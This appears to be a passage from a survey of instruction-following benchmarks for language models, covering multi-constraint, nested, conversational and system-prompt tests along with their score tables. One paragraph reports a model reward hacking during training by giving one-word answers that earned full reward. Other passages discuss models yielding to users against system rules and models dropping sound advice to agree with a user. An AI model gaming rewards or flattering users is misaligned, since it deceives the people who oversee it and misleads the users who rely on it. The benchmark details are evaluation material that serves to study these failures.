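*LsrIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models on linked constraints, uses a softer rule than ComplexBench. It multiplies the credit for a step by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, for each earlier failure. If only the first step in a chain of three fails, a plain average gives 2/3, the ComplexBench rule gives 0, and the softer rule with λ = 0.5 gives 1/3.

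### How models scored on ComplexBench

Wen and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The scores are the percentage of questions with a "yes" after adjustment:

| Model | And | Chain | Selection | Selection and Chain | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 88.1 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 67.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.8 | 73.3 | 70.6 | 57.1 | 75.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.5 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 50.5 | 68.2 |
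| Mistral 7B | 73.7 | 56.0 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 59.2 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is almost level with GPT-4 on And items but 20 points behind on Selection, so a test with only And items would not have shown most of the difference between them.

Another test used groups of items that share the same branches but have different conditions. In one group, the *Mona Lisa* is replaced by a painting of a galloping horse, so the other branch becomes correct. A model passes the group only if it gets every version completely right, much as reliable@k requires for cousin prompts. On groups with nested conditions, GPT-4 passed 14.9%, and the smaller models passed none. All-or-nothing scoring lowers these figures, but the test exposes models that tend to follow one branch regardless of the condition.

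GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall score fell from 68.2% to 65.2% when it received the request as separate messages, one per step. Wen and colleagues suspect that errors in early steps carried over into later ones.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Ren and colleagues report 66.1 on ComplexBench, while Goldstein and colleagues report 32.4 on its English version. In Ren and colleagues' results, the small Qwen3 8B scored 78.5, ahead of GPT-4o at 71.6, so newer models have probably improved considerably on this benchmark.

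### Nested regions in IFHierBench

A constraint can also apply to just one part of the answer. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) contains 600 prompts, 150 at each of four depths of nesting. At depth 0, a constraint covers the whole answer, as when a poem about a cat must be in lowercase. At depth 1, it might cover one section, as when the "Imagery" section of a rap about an abyss must be in capitals. At depths 2 and 3, the constrained part is inside another part, such as one item of a list in a field of a JSON object.

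Mao and Chen began with 1,232 prompts from popular open-source applications. Of the 606 that specified a structured format, 68% had at least one nested level, which is good evidence that nesting is common. But only 25 of the 606, about 4%, reached depth 3 or more, the range covered by the deepest quarter of the benchmark.

The construction has three stages:

1. GPT-5.4 strips an IFEval prompt down to its task, lists words related to it, and picks formats that would suit it.
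2. A program builds a tree of regions and draws from 35 kinds of constraint, 10 on structure and 25 on content. It uses a table of conflicting pairs and also compares the values.
3. Templates turn the tree into a written request, and the program assembles a matching checker.

In one example, the model must write a news brief as a JSON object with a headline and three bullet points. The headline must include "report" and "policy" and be no longer than 60 characters. The program calculates that the two words and a space need 13 characters, so the limit can be met. It would reject a limit of 10.

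The checker first finds the headline and then looks for the required words in it. A flat checker would accept "policy" anywhere in the answer. But if the answer isn't valid JSON, the checker can't find the headline, and every constraint on the object's contents also fails.

These are the all-constraints pass rates for five of the seven models:

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Overall |
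|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 33.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.3 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 15.5 |

The biggest drop is at the first level of nesting, where every model lost at least 37 points. Mao and Chen suggest this is because training data contains mostly flat constraints. Strict checking may also contribute, because from depth 1 onward a single formatting slip can make a whole region unreadable. The published example checker parses the answer directly as JSON, so a friendly opening sentence would fail the item unless an earlier step cleans up the text.

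### Sections of a document in LIFT-Bench

LIFT-Bench, the test Goldstein and colleagues built alongside their training set, applies the same idea to longer writing. The model must draft a document from a topic and an outline. In one item, about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must be in German, explain how the tournament began, and use the word "tournament" at least three times.

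The topics come from Wikipedia. A language model fills in the outlines and proposes constraints, and the builder sets how many constraints each section gets. Programs check language, word counts, capitals and emoji, while a model judge checks content, tables, lists and code. Following the outline counts for 10% of the score and the other constraints for 90%. Because many of those other constraints concern what a section must discuss, a document that gets the format right but ignores the topic scores poorly.

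Checking only the constraints can miss failures on the task itself. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* tested eight models on mathematics problems whose answers had to include between 1 and 16 keywords. The models met over 94% of the keyword constraints on average, but their average success rate on the mathematics was only 84%.

LIFT-Bench has 784 items. Eight of its ten subsets use outlines, and the other two are "flat", meaning that there is no outline and every constraint applies to the whole document. The scores below are out of 100:

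| Model | Short outline, fewest constraints | Short outline, most constraints | All outlined items | Flat items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97 | 93 | 96 | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 97 | 92 | 95 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94 | 82 | 90 | 72 |
| GPT-5 nano | 71 | 47 | 59 | 71 |

GPT-5.5 scores far higher on LIFT-Bench than on IFHierBench, partly because LIFT-Bench gives credit for each constraint met. The prompt also lists each constraint under the section it belongs to, which makes it much easier for the model to determine where each one applies.

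The judge may also score the models too high. Goldstein and colleagues found that it was more accurate when given only the relevant section instead of the whole document. Even so, it accepted 45 of the 78 passages that human labelers had rejected.

The low scores on flat items are surprising because those items have far fewer constraints. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that constraints on a whole document are the hardest kind. Another possible reason is that the constraints conflict. Their pipeline doesn't check whether a task's constraints are compatible, and in a flat item they all apply to the same text. Two constraints in the ice hockey example already fit together awkwardly, because a German writer would normally use "Turnier" instead of "tournament".

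The clearest benefit of checking content appeared in training. After 180 steps on IFTrain, a training set for IFBench-style constraints, 28.5% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers had fewer than 30 words and still earned at least 80% of the reward. By step 390, the share had risen to 38%. When asked for a chapter of an alternative history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the model answered "China" and received the full reward. Goldstein and colleagues call this kind of over-optimisation reward hacking.

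With LIFT-Train, the training set that also rewards content, no answers were both this short and this highly rewarded. The sections don't seem to be the reason, because a version without outlines also avoided the collapse. However, that version still asked for documents, while IFTrain uses ordinary user requests, some of which suit a short reply. The comparison therefore supports rewarding content but doesn't fully isolate its effect.

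Training results also suggest that following constraints by section is partly a separate skill. Qwen3 32B scored 69.1 on the outlined items before training, 79.8 after training on flat items alone, and 91.9 after training on both flat and outlined items.

### Conditions and tools in real agent instructions

All three benchmarks use requests that somebody wrote or assembled for a test. *AGENTIF* instead takes its instructions from 50 working agents, 40 from public code collections and 10 from industry. GPT-4o wrote about 20 user requests for each agent, and annotators rewrote them to sound realistic. GPT-4o then extracted the constraints block by block, and people checked each one. The benchmark has 707 items with 8,415 constraints, and its longest instruction has 15,630 words.

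Some constraints are plain statements, some apply only under a condition, and others are implied by an example of the desired output. Tool constraints concern the programs that an agent can call, such as which ones it may use and what values it must give them. These are the percentages met:

| Model | Plain | Conditional | Shown by example | Tool | Items with every constraint met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
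| o1-mini | 59.8 | 37.5 | 80.8 | 43.2 | 26.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 57.5 | 35.6 | 82.7 | 43.2 | 27.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1 | 41.4 | 87.0 | 44.4 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 36.6 | 71.4 | 43.5 | 19.9 |

Conditional constraints were about 15 to 22 points harder than plain ones for these models. When the models broke tool constraints, they mostly used a forbidden tool or failed to use a required one. About a quarter of the instructions also contain rules about other rules, such as which of two constraints takes priority.

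The conditional scores only measure whether a model applies a constraint when its condition is met. If the condition isn't met, *AGENTIF* leaves the constraint out of the score, so a model loses nothing on that constraint by applying it anyway. In the sleep post example, unwanted capitals wouldn't lower the conditional score of a post that never mentions coffee.

The benchmark didn't separate these models well even in 2024 and 2025, when they were released. The small Llama model met 53.6% of all constraints, only six points fewer than o1-mini. Ren and colleagues have since reported 64.4% for Qwen3 8B, higher than any score in the original paper.

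### Separating structure from the number of constraints

Prompts with linked constraints often contain more constraints, so a low score may just mean that the model had more to do. Kutomanov makes this objection to ComplexBench, arguing that the number of constraints can't be separated from the difficulty of the task. He also points out that in *AGENTIF* the number of constraints depends on the original instruction, not on the experimenter. Success on *AGENTIF* falls as instructions get longer and as constraints increase, but neither comparison isolates the effect of conditions.

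In ComplexBench, GPT-4 scored 88.1% on And items and 81.5% on single-level Selection items, although the And items have more constraints on average (4.1 versus 2.1). The number of constraints therefore can't explain the lower Selection score. Length might, since the Selection items are nearly three times as long, and so might the dependency rule, which can turn one mistake into several. Chain items also have lower scores than And items, but they have more constraints, so their scores are weaker evidence that linking constraints makes items harder.

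IFHierBench doesn't hold the number of constraints fixed across depths. Gemini 3 Flash's per-constraint rate is higher than its all-constraints rate at every depth, but lower overall (24.1% against 33.2%). This can happen only if the deeper prompts have more constraints and so count for more in the overall per-constraint rate. The figures for all seven models are consistent only if a depth-3 prompt has nearly six times as many constraints as a depth-0 prompt, and a depth-1 prompt has between two and three times as many.

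The extra constraints could account for much of the decline. If GPT-5.5 handled each constraint as well as it did at depth 0, and its errors were independent, the extra constraints alone would lower its score from 86.7% to about 68% at depth 1 and 44% at depth 3. Its actual scores were 49.3% and 35.3%. Something besides the number of constraints seems to matter, especially at the first level, but the fall from 86.7% to 35.3% doesn't measure the effect of nesting alone.

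Goldstein and colleagues control for the number of constraints in two ways. Among items with ten constraints or fewer, all but one of the models they compared still did significantly worse without an outline. They also measured scores on sections whose own number of constraints stayed the same while the rest of the document gained more. For each step up in the document's constraint level, the section's score fell by 0.4 points for Kimi K3, 1.5 for GPT-5.5 and 5.5 for GPT-5 nano. Strong models can evidently handle many constraints when it is clear where each one belongs.

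*Video-IFBench* (2026) provides the cleanest test of conditions. In its tasks, the correct branch depends on what happens in a video. It kept that branch unchanged and added false ones, so the model had the same constraints to meet but more conditions to rule out. Going from two branches to four lowered Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate from 66.7% to 56.5% and Qwen3.5-397B's from 58.0% to 39.1%. Part of the difficulty may lie in understanding the video, but choosing among conditions clearly adds to it.

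*AGENTIF* took conditional constraints that four models had failed, removed the condition, and told the models to always meet the constraint. More than 30% of the failures became passes, and the paper attributes those failures to mistakes in checking the condition. That share is probably too high, because the experiment retested only failures, and any small change to a prompt can turn some failures into passes. Correcting for this would require also rewording failed unconditional constraints and counting how many become passes.

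## Spreading instructions over a conversation

So far, nearly every test has put all its constraints into one message. People rarely use a chat assistant that way. They ask for a draft, read it, shorten it, drop a rule that isn't working, and return to something they mentioned earlier. Some benchmark builders therefore argue that single-message tests don't measure an ability users need: working out which of the instructions given so far still apply. IFBench's rewrite setting tests this only to a small extent, since it includes just one earlier request and answer.

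The sleep post can show what a model has to track:

| Turn | The user writes | Active constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Write a blog post on sleeping well. At least 400 words and no commas." | At least 400 words; no commas |
| 2 | "Put it all in lowercase." | At least 400 words; no commas; lowercase |
| 3 | "That's too long for the newsletter. Keep it under 150 words." | Under 150 words; no commas; lowercase |
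| 4 | "It reads oddly. Commas are fine after all." | Under 150 words; lowercase |

The lowercase rule applies until the end of the conversation, although the user never repeats it. The third message replaces the length limit, and the fourth withdraws the ban on commas. If a checker enforced every constraint stated so far, no answer could pass from turn 3 onwards, because it would need both at least 400 words and fewer than 150. If the checker enforced only the latest message, it would accept 500 words in capitals at turn 4. The builder therefore has to store a separate list of active constraints for each turn.

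Withdrawals are awkward to test. At turn 4 the user permits commas but doesn't require them, so a model that missed the message and kept avoiding commas would still pass. To catch that mistake, the user would have to ask for something the old rule forbids, such as a comma-separated list of foods.

The builder must also decide who writes the assistant's earlier answers. In a fixed history, they are written in advance and every model sees the same text. In a live history, the tested model writes them, and its mistakes stay in the conversation. The user's messages can come from a script in both cases.

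### A turn that adds a constraint

The simplest kind of new turn adds a condition and leaves the old ones in force. He, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-IF*, extended IFEval in this way to conversations of three turns:

1. Use an IFEval prompt as the first message.
2. For each of the next two messages, pick one of IFEval's kinds of constraint at random and have a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, phrase it as something a user might write next.
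3. Have the same model look for constraints that conflict across turns, and have people remove the conversations that contain them.
4. Translate the remaining conversations into seven other languages, with native-level annotators correcting the results. They rewrote about 15% of the translations.

This process produced 4,501 conversations in eight languages. The third step would remove the sleep conversation because its two length limits contradict each other. Multi-IF therefore tests whether a model can follow a growing set of constraints, but it doesn't include users who change their minds.

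The history is live. At every turn, programs check the new answer against all the constraints stated up to that point, and the score is the average of IFEval's four rates. These are averages over the eight languages:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 87.7 | 78.3 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.4 | 78.2 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 72.4 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.7 | 71.5 | 60.9 |
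| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72.5 | 57.0 | 49.6 |

All 14 models scored lower with each turn, but later answers also had more constraints to meet, so the drop can't be attributed to conversation alone. The drop also varied greatly by language. From the first turn to the third, o1-preview lost 8 points in English and 30 in Russian. Its first-turn scores in the two languages were only two points apart, so poor Russian can't easily explain the difference. Errors in Russian were especially common for constraints on how an answer begins or ends, so those constraints, or the programs that check them, may be part of the reason.

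A low score at turn 3 could mean that the model stopped meeting a constraint or that it never met it. To distinguish these cases, He and colleagues compute two ratios. The forgetting ratio is the share of constraints met in one turn that the model breaks in the next. The correction ratio is the share of broken constraints that the model later meets. The two o1 models corrected about 25%, more than any other model, and He and colleagues credit this to the models' hidden reasoning.

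Unexpectedly, models stopped following more of the original constraints between turns 1 and 2 than between turns 2 and 3, possibly because the constraints they still followed at turn 2, after one new message, were the easier ones.

A model may fail to follow an earlier instruction because it can't fit it in with a new one, even if it hasn't forgotten it. *MMMT-IF* (2024) has better evidence on whether models lose track of instructions. It scatters instructions through long chats about images, and three leading models of the time followed 81% of them on average at turn 1 but 64% at turn 20. People who wrote reference answers for the same chats followed 94%. Repeating all the instructions at the end of the input raised the models' score by 22.3 points on average. Since repetition made the instructions easier to find but no easier to carry out, finding them was evidently a large part of the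 problem.

### A turn that follows up, refines or returns

A new message can also change what the conversation is about. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *StructFlowBench*, name six relations between a message and what came before. Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, in *MT-Eval*, had already used four similar ones: recollection, expansion, refinement and follow-up. In a conversation about sleep, the six might look like this:

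| Relation | The user's next message or messages |
|---|---|
| Follow-up | "Why does a cool bedroom help?" |
| Refinement | "That was too technical. Explain it to a ten-year-old." |
| Recall | "Back to the coffee advice from earlier. Does tea count?" |
| Expansion | Separate questions about light, noise and temperature, all branching off one overview |
| Summary | "Put everything we've covered into five points." |
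| Unrelatedness | "How do I descale a kettle?" |

To build a conversation, Li and colleagues choose a topic, a kind of task, a type of user (expert or not) and a sequence of relations between turns. GPT-4o turns these into a short plan and then writes the conversation, including the assistant's answers. It also extracts the constraints in each message, and people check them. Every relation except unrelatedness adds a structural constraint, which requires the answer to fit the earlier turns in the intended way. The set has 155 conversations with 643 turns and 1,775 constraints.

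The conversation history is fixed, and GPT-4o judges the tested model's answer at each turn. Of the five structural constraints, refinement was the hardest for all 13 models. DeepSeek-V3, the best model overall, satisfied 80% of the refinement constraints and at least 92% of each of the other four types. A failure on refinement suggests that the model didn't treat the new message as a revision of the previous one.

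The fixed history makes refinement slightly artificial, though. People usually refine a request because the last answer disappointed them, but here GPT-4o wrote that answer, so the tested model has to repair a draft it might never have produced.

Li and colleagues also tried to show that their conversations are realistic by having GPT-4o rate 50 conversations from each of five collections for coherence, clear goals and natural transitions. StructFlowBench came first, and WildChat, the only collection of real conversations, came last. Li and colleagues describe the WildChat samples as low in quality. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o gives higher ratings to tidy conversations, which real users don't tend to produce. If so, a high rating is a reason to doubt that a conversation resembles real use.

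### A turn that tests memory, editing or consistency

In Multi-IF, the model has to remember rules. It may also need to remember facts about the user, earlier drafts and its own claims. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, test these with four categories of conversation:

| Category | An example with the sleep post |
|---|---|
| Instruction retention | The user bans commas in the first message and asks about naps five messages later. |
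| Inference memory | The user mentions working nights, then later asks for a bedtime routine without repeating it. |
| Reliable versioned editing | After three drafts, the user wants the second draft back with the third draft's title. |
| Self-coherence | The model has advised against coffee after 4 p.m., and the user insists that 6 p.m. is surely fine. |

In the last example, a model fails if it abandons sound advice just to agree with the user.

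The conversation histories are fixed, and only the tested model's answer to the final message is graded. Language models draft the conversations and human experts review and edit them, according to Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark. For each conversation, an annotator writes one yes/no question about the final answer, which a judge model uses to grade it. For the night worker, the question might be whether the routine allows for sleeping by day. A failure therefore points to one detail, rule or version that the tested model lost or misused, which makes it easier to interpret than a failure on a long list of mixed constraints.

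When the benchmark appeared in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 41.4%. Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran (2026) reported in *MultiChallenge Update* that Gemini 3 Pro led in March 2026 with 65.7%, followed by GPT-5.1 at 63.4% and GPT-5 at 63.2%. They had replaced the judge and revised about 54 tasks by then, so the old and new scores are only roughly comparable.

Most of the improvement was in inference memory and instruction retention, while versioned editing and self-coherence remained hard. Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.0% on inference memory, but no model scored above 57.5% on versioned editing, where the average was about 38.5%. Editing requires more than recall, since the model has to identify the right draft, change what the user wants changed and leave everything else alone.

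In speech, people can revise an instruction before they finish giving it, as in "at least 400, no, make it 300 words". *Audio MultiChallenge* includes such corrections in a test built from 452 spoken conversations with 47 speakers.

### A turn that reports an error

Users also send messages to say what went wrong. *Ask, Fail, Repeat* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds its whole benchmark, Meeseeks, around such messages. In its example, a user asks for a 400-word story containing three keywords, and the model writes 410 words and leaves out "wolf". The next message lists both errors and asks for the story again. The model gets up to three attempts in all.

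The conversation history contains the model's own earlier answers. The main score at each attempt is the share of answers that meet every requirement. The roughly 700 requests are in Chinese. Wang and colleagues left out matters of taste, so each requirement, such as a word count or a number of comments, can be checked objectively.

An accurate checker is especially important here, because a wrong verdict becomes a false complaint in the next message. Models often add remarks like "I hope you like it" to their work, which would make a word count inaccurate. Earlier methods had a judge copy out the relevant text, but it made errors when copying long answers. In Meeseeks, a language model instead writes a few lines of code to extract the text. This raised the overall accuracy of checking from 78.7% to 98.4%.

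The last column below is calculated from the published scores. It gives the net share of first-attempt failures that the model had repaired by the third attempt:

| Model | First attempt | Second | Third | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 58.3 | 73.4 | 78.1 | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 48.2 | 61.3 | 69.7 | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.9 | 57.3 | 66.1 | 47% |
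| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.6 | 48.5 | 54.7 | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5 | 35.2 | 39.5 | 18% |

Claude scored 12 points higher with reasoning than without it at the first attempt, but less than 4 points higher at the third. Wang and colleagues suggest that the feedback partly substituted for reasoning. That is plausible, but the version without reasoning also had more failures left to repair, probably including easier ones. The two versions repaired fairly similar shares of their failures.

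The experiment also lacks a control in which the user asks again without saying what was wrong. Models often pass on a second try by chance, as they did on IFEval++, so not all of the gain comes from using feedback.

A model that fails on the third attempt is unlikely to have overlooked the requirement, because it has already been told exactly what was wrong. At that stage, GPT-4o mini still missed about half of the word-count requirements and o3-mini about a fifth. Most models also struggled to mix languages, such as equal parts Chinese and English. These failures look like limits on what the models can do, whereas many Multi-IF failures may come from losing track of instructions. However, real users rarely report errors this precisely, and someone who finds a story too long is unlikely to say that it has 410 words.

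### Standing rules in a system prompt

In the sleep conversation, the newest instruction takes precedence. But a company may put rules in the system prompt that users have no authority to change, and the model has to follow those rules throughout the conversation, even when a later user message contradicts them.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *SysBench* from thousands of system prompts collected from online logs. Annotators selected and rewrote 500 of them and added five user messages to each, partly with GPT-4o's help. One system prompt tells the model to act as a calculator and start every answer with "Beep-beep". Of the 2,500 user messages, 1,951 are compatible with the system prompt. The other 549 conflict with it, and the model should refuse or ignore the conflicting part.

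The user's five messages are scripted, and the tested model answers each in turn. For each message, annotators wrote a checklist of the system rules that apply, 2.4 on average. GPT-4o checks the answers against these lists, and its judgments matched human ones more than 94% of the time.

The benchmark measures the share of answers that follow every relevant rule. It also measures session stability, the share of a conversation's messages that the model answers correctly before its first failure. Later successes don't count, as with FollowBench's levels.

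| Model | Compatible messages | Conflicting messages | Session stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.8 | 71.4 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.6 | 76.5 | 53.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 75.8 | 68.3 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 67.4 | 52.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.9 | 47.7 | 20.8 |

GPT-4o's stability of 54.4% means that it got through an average of 2.7 of the five messages before its first mistake. If its mistakes had been independent, its overall pass rate of 76.4% would have given an average of about 2.4, so its mistakes were somewhat concentrated in certain conversations.

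Comparing a model's scores on messages that do and don't conflict with the system prompt helps to identify why it fails. Qwen2 72B did 15 points worse when the user's message conflicted with the system prompt, which suggests that it often followed the user instead. GPT-4 Turbo showed no such gap, so its failures were probably ordinary mistakes in carrying out the rules. A model that always obeyed the latest message would handle turn 3 of the sleep conversation correctly but fail on the conflicting messages in SysBench.

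### Changing topics and running out of patience in EvolIF

Most of these tests stop after a set number of turns, and none follows a list of constraints as it grows, shrinks and changes across several topics. Jia, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *One Battle After Another*, built EvolIF to do this. A program tracks three layers separately:

- **Topics:** the subjects raised so far, taken from IFEval's 541 prompts after removal of their constraints.
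- **Instructions:** for each topic, the list of constraints now in force.
- **Constraints:** the individual conditions and their values, such as the number of bullet points.

At each turn, the program continues the current topic, starts a new one or returns to an old one. It then adds, removes or modifies constraints on that topic's list and may change their values. The resulting list determines how the answer to that turn is checked.

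In one example, the user asks for a guide for teenagers on reviewing a book and wants it to start with a quotation. In the second message, the user asks for exactly three bullet points. In the third, the user moves on to a video game and asks for Markdown. In the fourth, the user returns to the book guide and changes the number of bullet points to five. The last answer must still start with a quotation, because that rule applies to the book guide, but it doesn't have to be in Markdown. A model can fail this turn by forgetting the earlier instructions for the book guide or by mixing them up with those for the video game.

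Language models write each step as a message from a simulated user, in one of 500 styles, such as playful and full of slang. Programs check that the message conveys the right topic and constraints. After three failed tries, a person reviews it. The published set has 150 conversations, and the script can continue for as long as a model keeps going. Jia and colleagues estimate that writing the whole set costs about $7.

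To avoid contradictions, they sort the constraints into 12 groups and allow at most one from each group on a list. This prevents two length limits from clashing, but it doesn't by itself prevent clashes between groups. For example, one group sets how an answer must begin and another sets its format, so a list could ask for a valid JSON object that begins with the word "kids", which is impossible.

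The conversation history contains the model's own answers, and every answer is scored. Programs check nine of the groups, while GPT-4.1 judges the other three: emotion, style and suitability for an age group. The simulated user starts with a patience of 3, loses one point for each answer that breaks any active constraint, and returns to 3 after a fully correct answer. Three failures in a row therefore end the conversation. After a failed answer, the user sends the next scripted message, whereas the user in Meeseeks points out the failure.

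Suppose a model passes (P) and fails (F) in this order: P P F P P P F F P F F F. The main measures are:

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Turns until patience runs out | 12 |
| Successful turns | Turns that meet every active constraint | 6 |
| Longest run | Most successful turns in a row | 3 |
| Recovery | How often a success follows a failed turn | 2 of 5, or 40% |
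| Stability | Share of turns that succeed | 6 of 12, or 50% |

Jia and colleagues average each measure over the conversations. Another measure gives partial credit by adding up the share of constraints met at each turn.

A model can be credited with a "recovery" without correcting its mistake, because the next message may concern another topic. The patience rule also limits some scores, because each conversation that runs out of patience ends with three failed turns. The last two count as failed chances to recover, and if the conversation has 12 turns, its stability can't exceed 75%.

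Here are the results for six of the ten models, none newer than late 2025:

| Model | Length | Successful turns | Longest run | Recovery | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 29.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 27.5% | 60.8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 24.3% | 54.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 10.2 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 19.5% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 15.9% | 44.4% |
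| Mistral Large 3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 15.8% | 38.6% |

The measures separate the models well, and the overall ranking was already fairly stable with 30 conversations. Lowering the patience to 1 made the conversations much shorter, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and MiniMax-M2 remained the top three.

What makes the conversations end is less clear. GPT-5 succeeded on 72.9% of its turns. If a model succeeds with probability p at each turn, independently, and q = 1 − p, the expected number of turns before three failures in a row is:

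(1 − q³) / (p × q³)

For p = 0.729, this is about 68 turns, but GPT-5 lasted 19, so its failures came in clusters. Jia and colleagues attribute the breakdowns to accumulating complexity and note that many models had their steepest losses at turns 4–5 and 11–12. The early losses are partly due to the patience rule, since no conversation can end before turn 3.

Another likely cause is that a constraint stays on the list after the model fails it. If the model can't meet that constraint, it will fail it at every later turn until the script removes the constraint or changes the topic. One group of constraints requires a keyword to appear an exact number of times. GPT-5 met 91% of these, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and MiniMax-M2 67%, but no other model reached 30%. The same three models lasted longest, in the same order.

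Strong models tend to do well at many tasks, so this doesn't prove that counting keywords decided the result. But we can't treat a short conversation in EvolIF as evidence of poor memory without checking which constraints ended it. A useful control would be to give the model the final list of constraints in a single message, since a failure there would show that the conversation wasn't the problem.

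Models may also fail because they haven't been told what the test requires. Jia and colleagues gave every model a system prompt that set out the requirements. On a sample of 50 conversations, removing it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's stability from 61.5% to 52.2%, while Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better without it.

### How the history affects what a failure means

The benchmarks differ in where the earlier answers come from and which answers they score, so similar failures can have different causes:

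| Benchmark | Earlier answers | Answers scored | What a failure chiefly suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-IF | The tested model's | All three | Dropping an earlier constraint, or never meeting it |
| StructFlowBench | GPT-4o's | Each turn | Misreading how a message relates to earlier ones |
| MultiChallenge | Written in advance | Only the last | Losing or misusing one earlier detail, rule or draft |
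| Meeseeks | The tested model's | Up to three attempts | Being unable to repair a named error |
| SysBench | The tested model's | All five | Breaking a standing rule, or yielding to the user |
| EvolIF | The tested model's | All, until patience runs out | Using the wrong list, or being unable to meet a constraint on it |

Li and colleagues chose a fixed history for StructFlowBench because it gives every model the same starting point, so a mistake at turn 2 can't affect the score at turn 3. But if the earlier answers in that history are all in lowercase, a model may imitate them without having kept track of the rule.

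Jia and colleagues object that a fixed script leaves out how a model's own answers affect later turns. If a model mistakenly writes in capitals at turn 2, a live history includes that text at turn 3, and the model may repeat the mistake. Users face this problem too, so a live history better reflects what they will experience, but it makes the cause of a particular failure harder to identify because by turn 3 each model is answering a different conversation. Tests that combine several turns with many constraints, such as *ComplexIF*, have even more possible causes of failure.

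A builder could run the same user messages with both kinds of history. If a model passes turn 4 of the sleep conversation after three correct answers written in advance but fails after three of its own, its earlier answers probably caused the failure. If it fails both times, the next step is to test whether it can follow "under 150 words, all in lowercase" when given in a single message.

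## Whether added constraints interfere or small error rates multiply

Even when all the constraints are in a single message rather than spread across a conversation, a failure can have two explanations. The first is that small error rates multiply. Suppose the message sets ten constraints and the model meets each of them 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will meet all ten in 0.95¹⁰ of its answers, or about 60%, even though it is no worse at any single constraint. In that case, a longer list tests no new ability. The second explanation is that constraints interfere with one another. For example, the model might keep to a word limit less reliably when it must also avoid commas and end with a question, which would make combining constraints a separate ability.

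Both accounts predict falling scores, so a fall like the one in *ComplexIF* between one constraint and three doesn't show which is right. Long lists may be useful even if errors only multiply. Two models that meet single constraints 99% and 98% of the time are hard to tell apart, but with ten constraints they would score 90% and 82%. Reliable@k magnifies small differences in a similar way. If errors only multiply, though, a builder could learn just as much from a large enough set of single-constraint items.

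"Interference" can also mean either that each constraint's pass rate falls when others are added or that failures tend to occur together. Suppose a model meets each of four constraints 90% of the time when given that constraint alone and 70% of the time when given all four, and its failures in the second case are independent of one another. It will meet all four in 24% of its answers, instead of the 66% that the 90% rates would predict. The constraints clearly interfere in the first sense, yet the failures are uncorrelated, so the two effects have to be tested separately.

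### How Constraint Saturation Evaluation varies the number

The most direct test of the dispute is Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), which Vasileva released in August 2026. It gives 15 models short writing tasks with one to 12 constraints. The constraints are drawn from 36 kinds, and a program checks each one. Some fix the number of words or sentences, forbid a letter, or require every word to be different. Others require a table, a sentence that correctly states the text's word count, or sentences that each begin with the last word of the one before.

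A program builds each prompt in four steps:

1. Draw the chosen number of different constraints from the pool.
2. Fill in their values from ranges that are the same at every list length, such as 40 to 60 for an exact word count.
3. Check whether the constraints can hold together. If they can't, discard the set and draw again.
4. Shuffle the constraints and attach them to a topic, such as renewable energy.

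The third step is a solvability filter. It always blocks some pairs of constraints, such as sentences that keep getting longer and sentences that alternate between short and long. It blocks other pairs only for certain values, such as when the answer must include "telephone" but avoid the letter "e".

This filter discards about 32% of the sets of four constraints, 82% of the sets of eight and 98% of the sets of 12. The largest remaining sets therefore contain mostly constraints that combine easily. Vasileva checked whether these constraints were easier or harder on their own and found no significant difference.

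### What happened to the two pass rates

The per-constraint pass rate fell slowly. For k constraints, the average over all models closely follows

per-constraint rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

so each added constraint reduces the rate to about 92% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted the formula to lists of one to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to 12 with an average error of only 0.2 points.

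The all-constraints pass rate fell much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with 12. It dropped below half by three constraints for 12 of the 15 models, and at seven for GPT-5.5, the best model. With eight constraints, the models still met 40.7% of the individual constraints.

The averages hide very different models. These are per-constraint rates:

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 |
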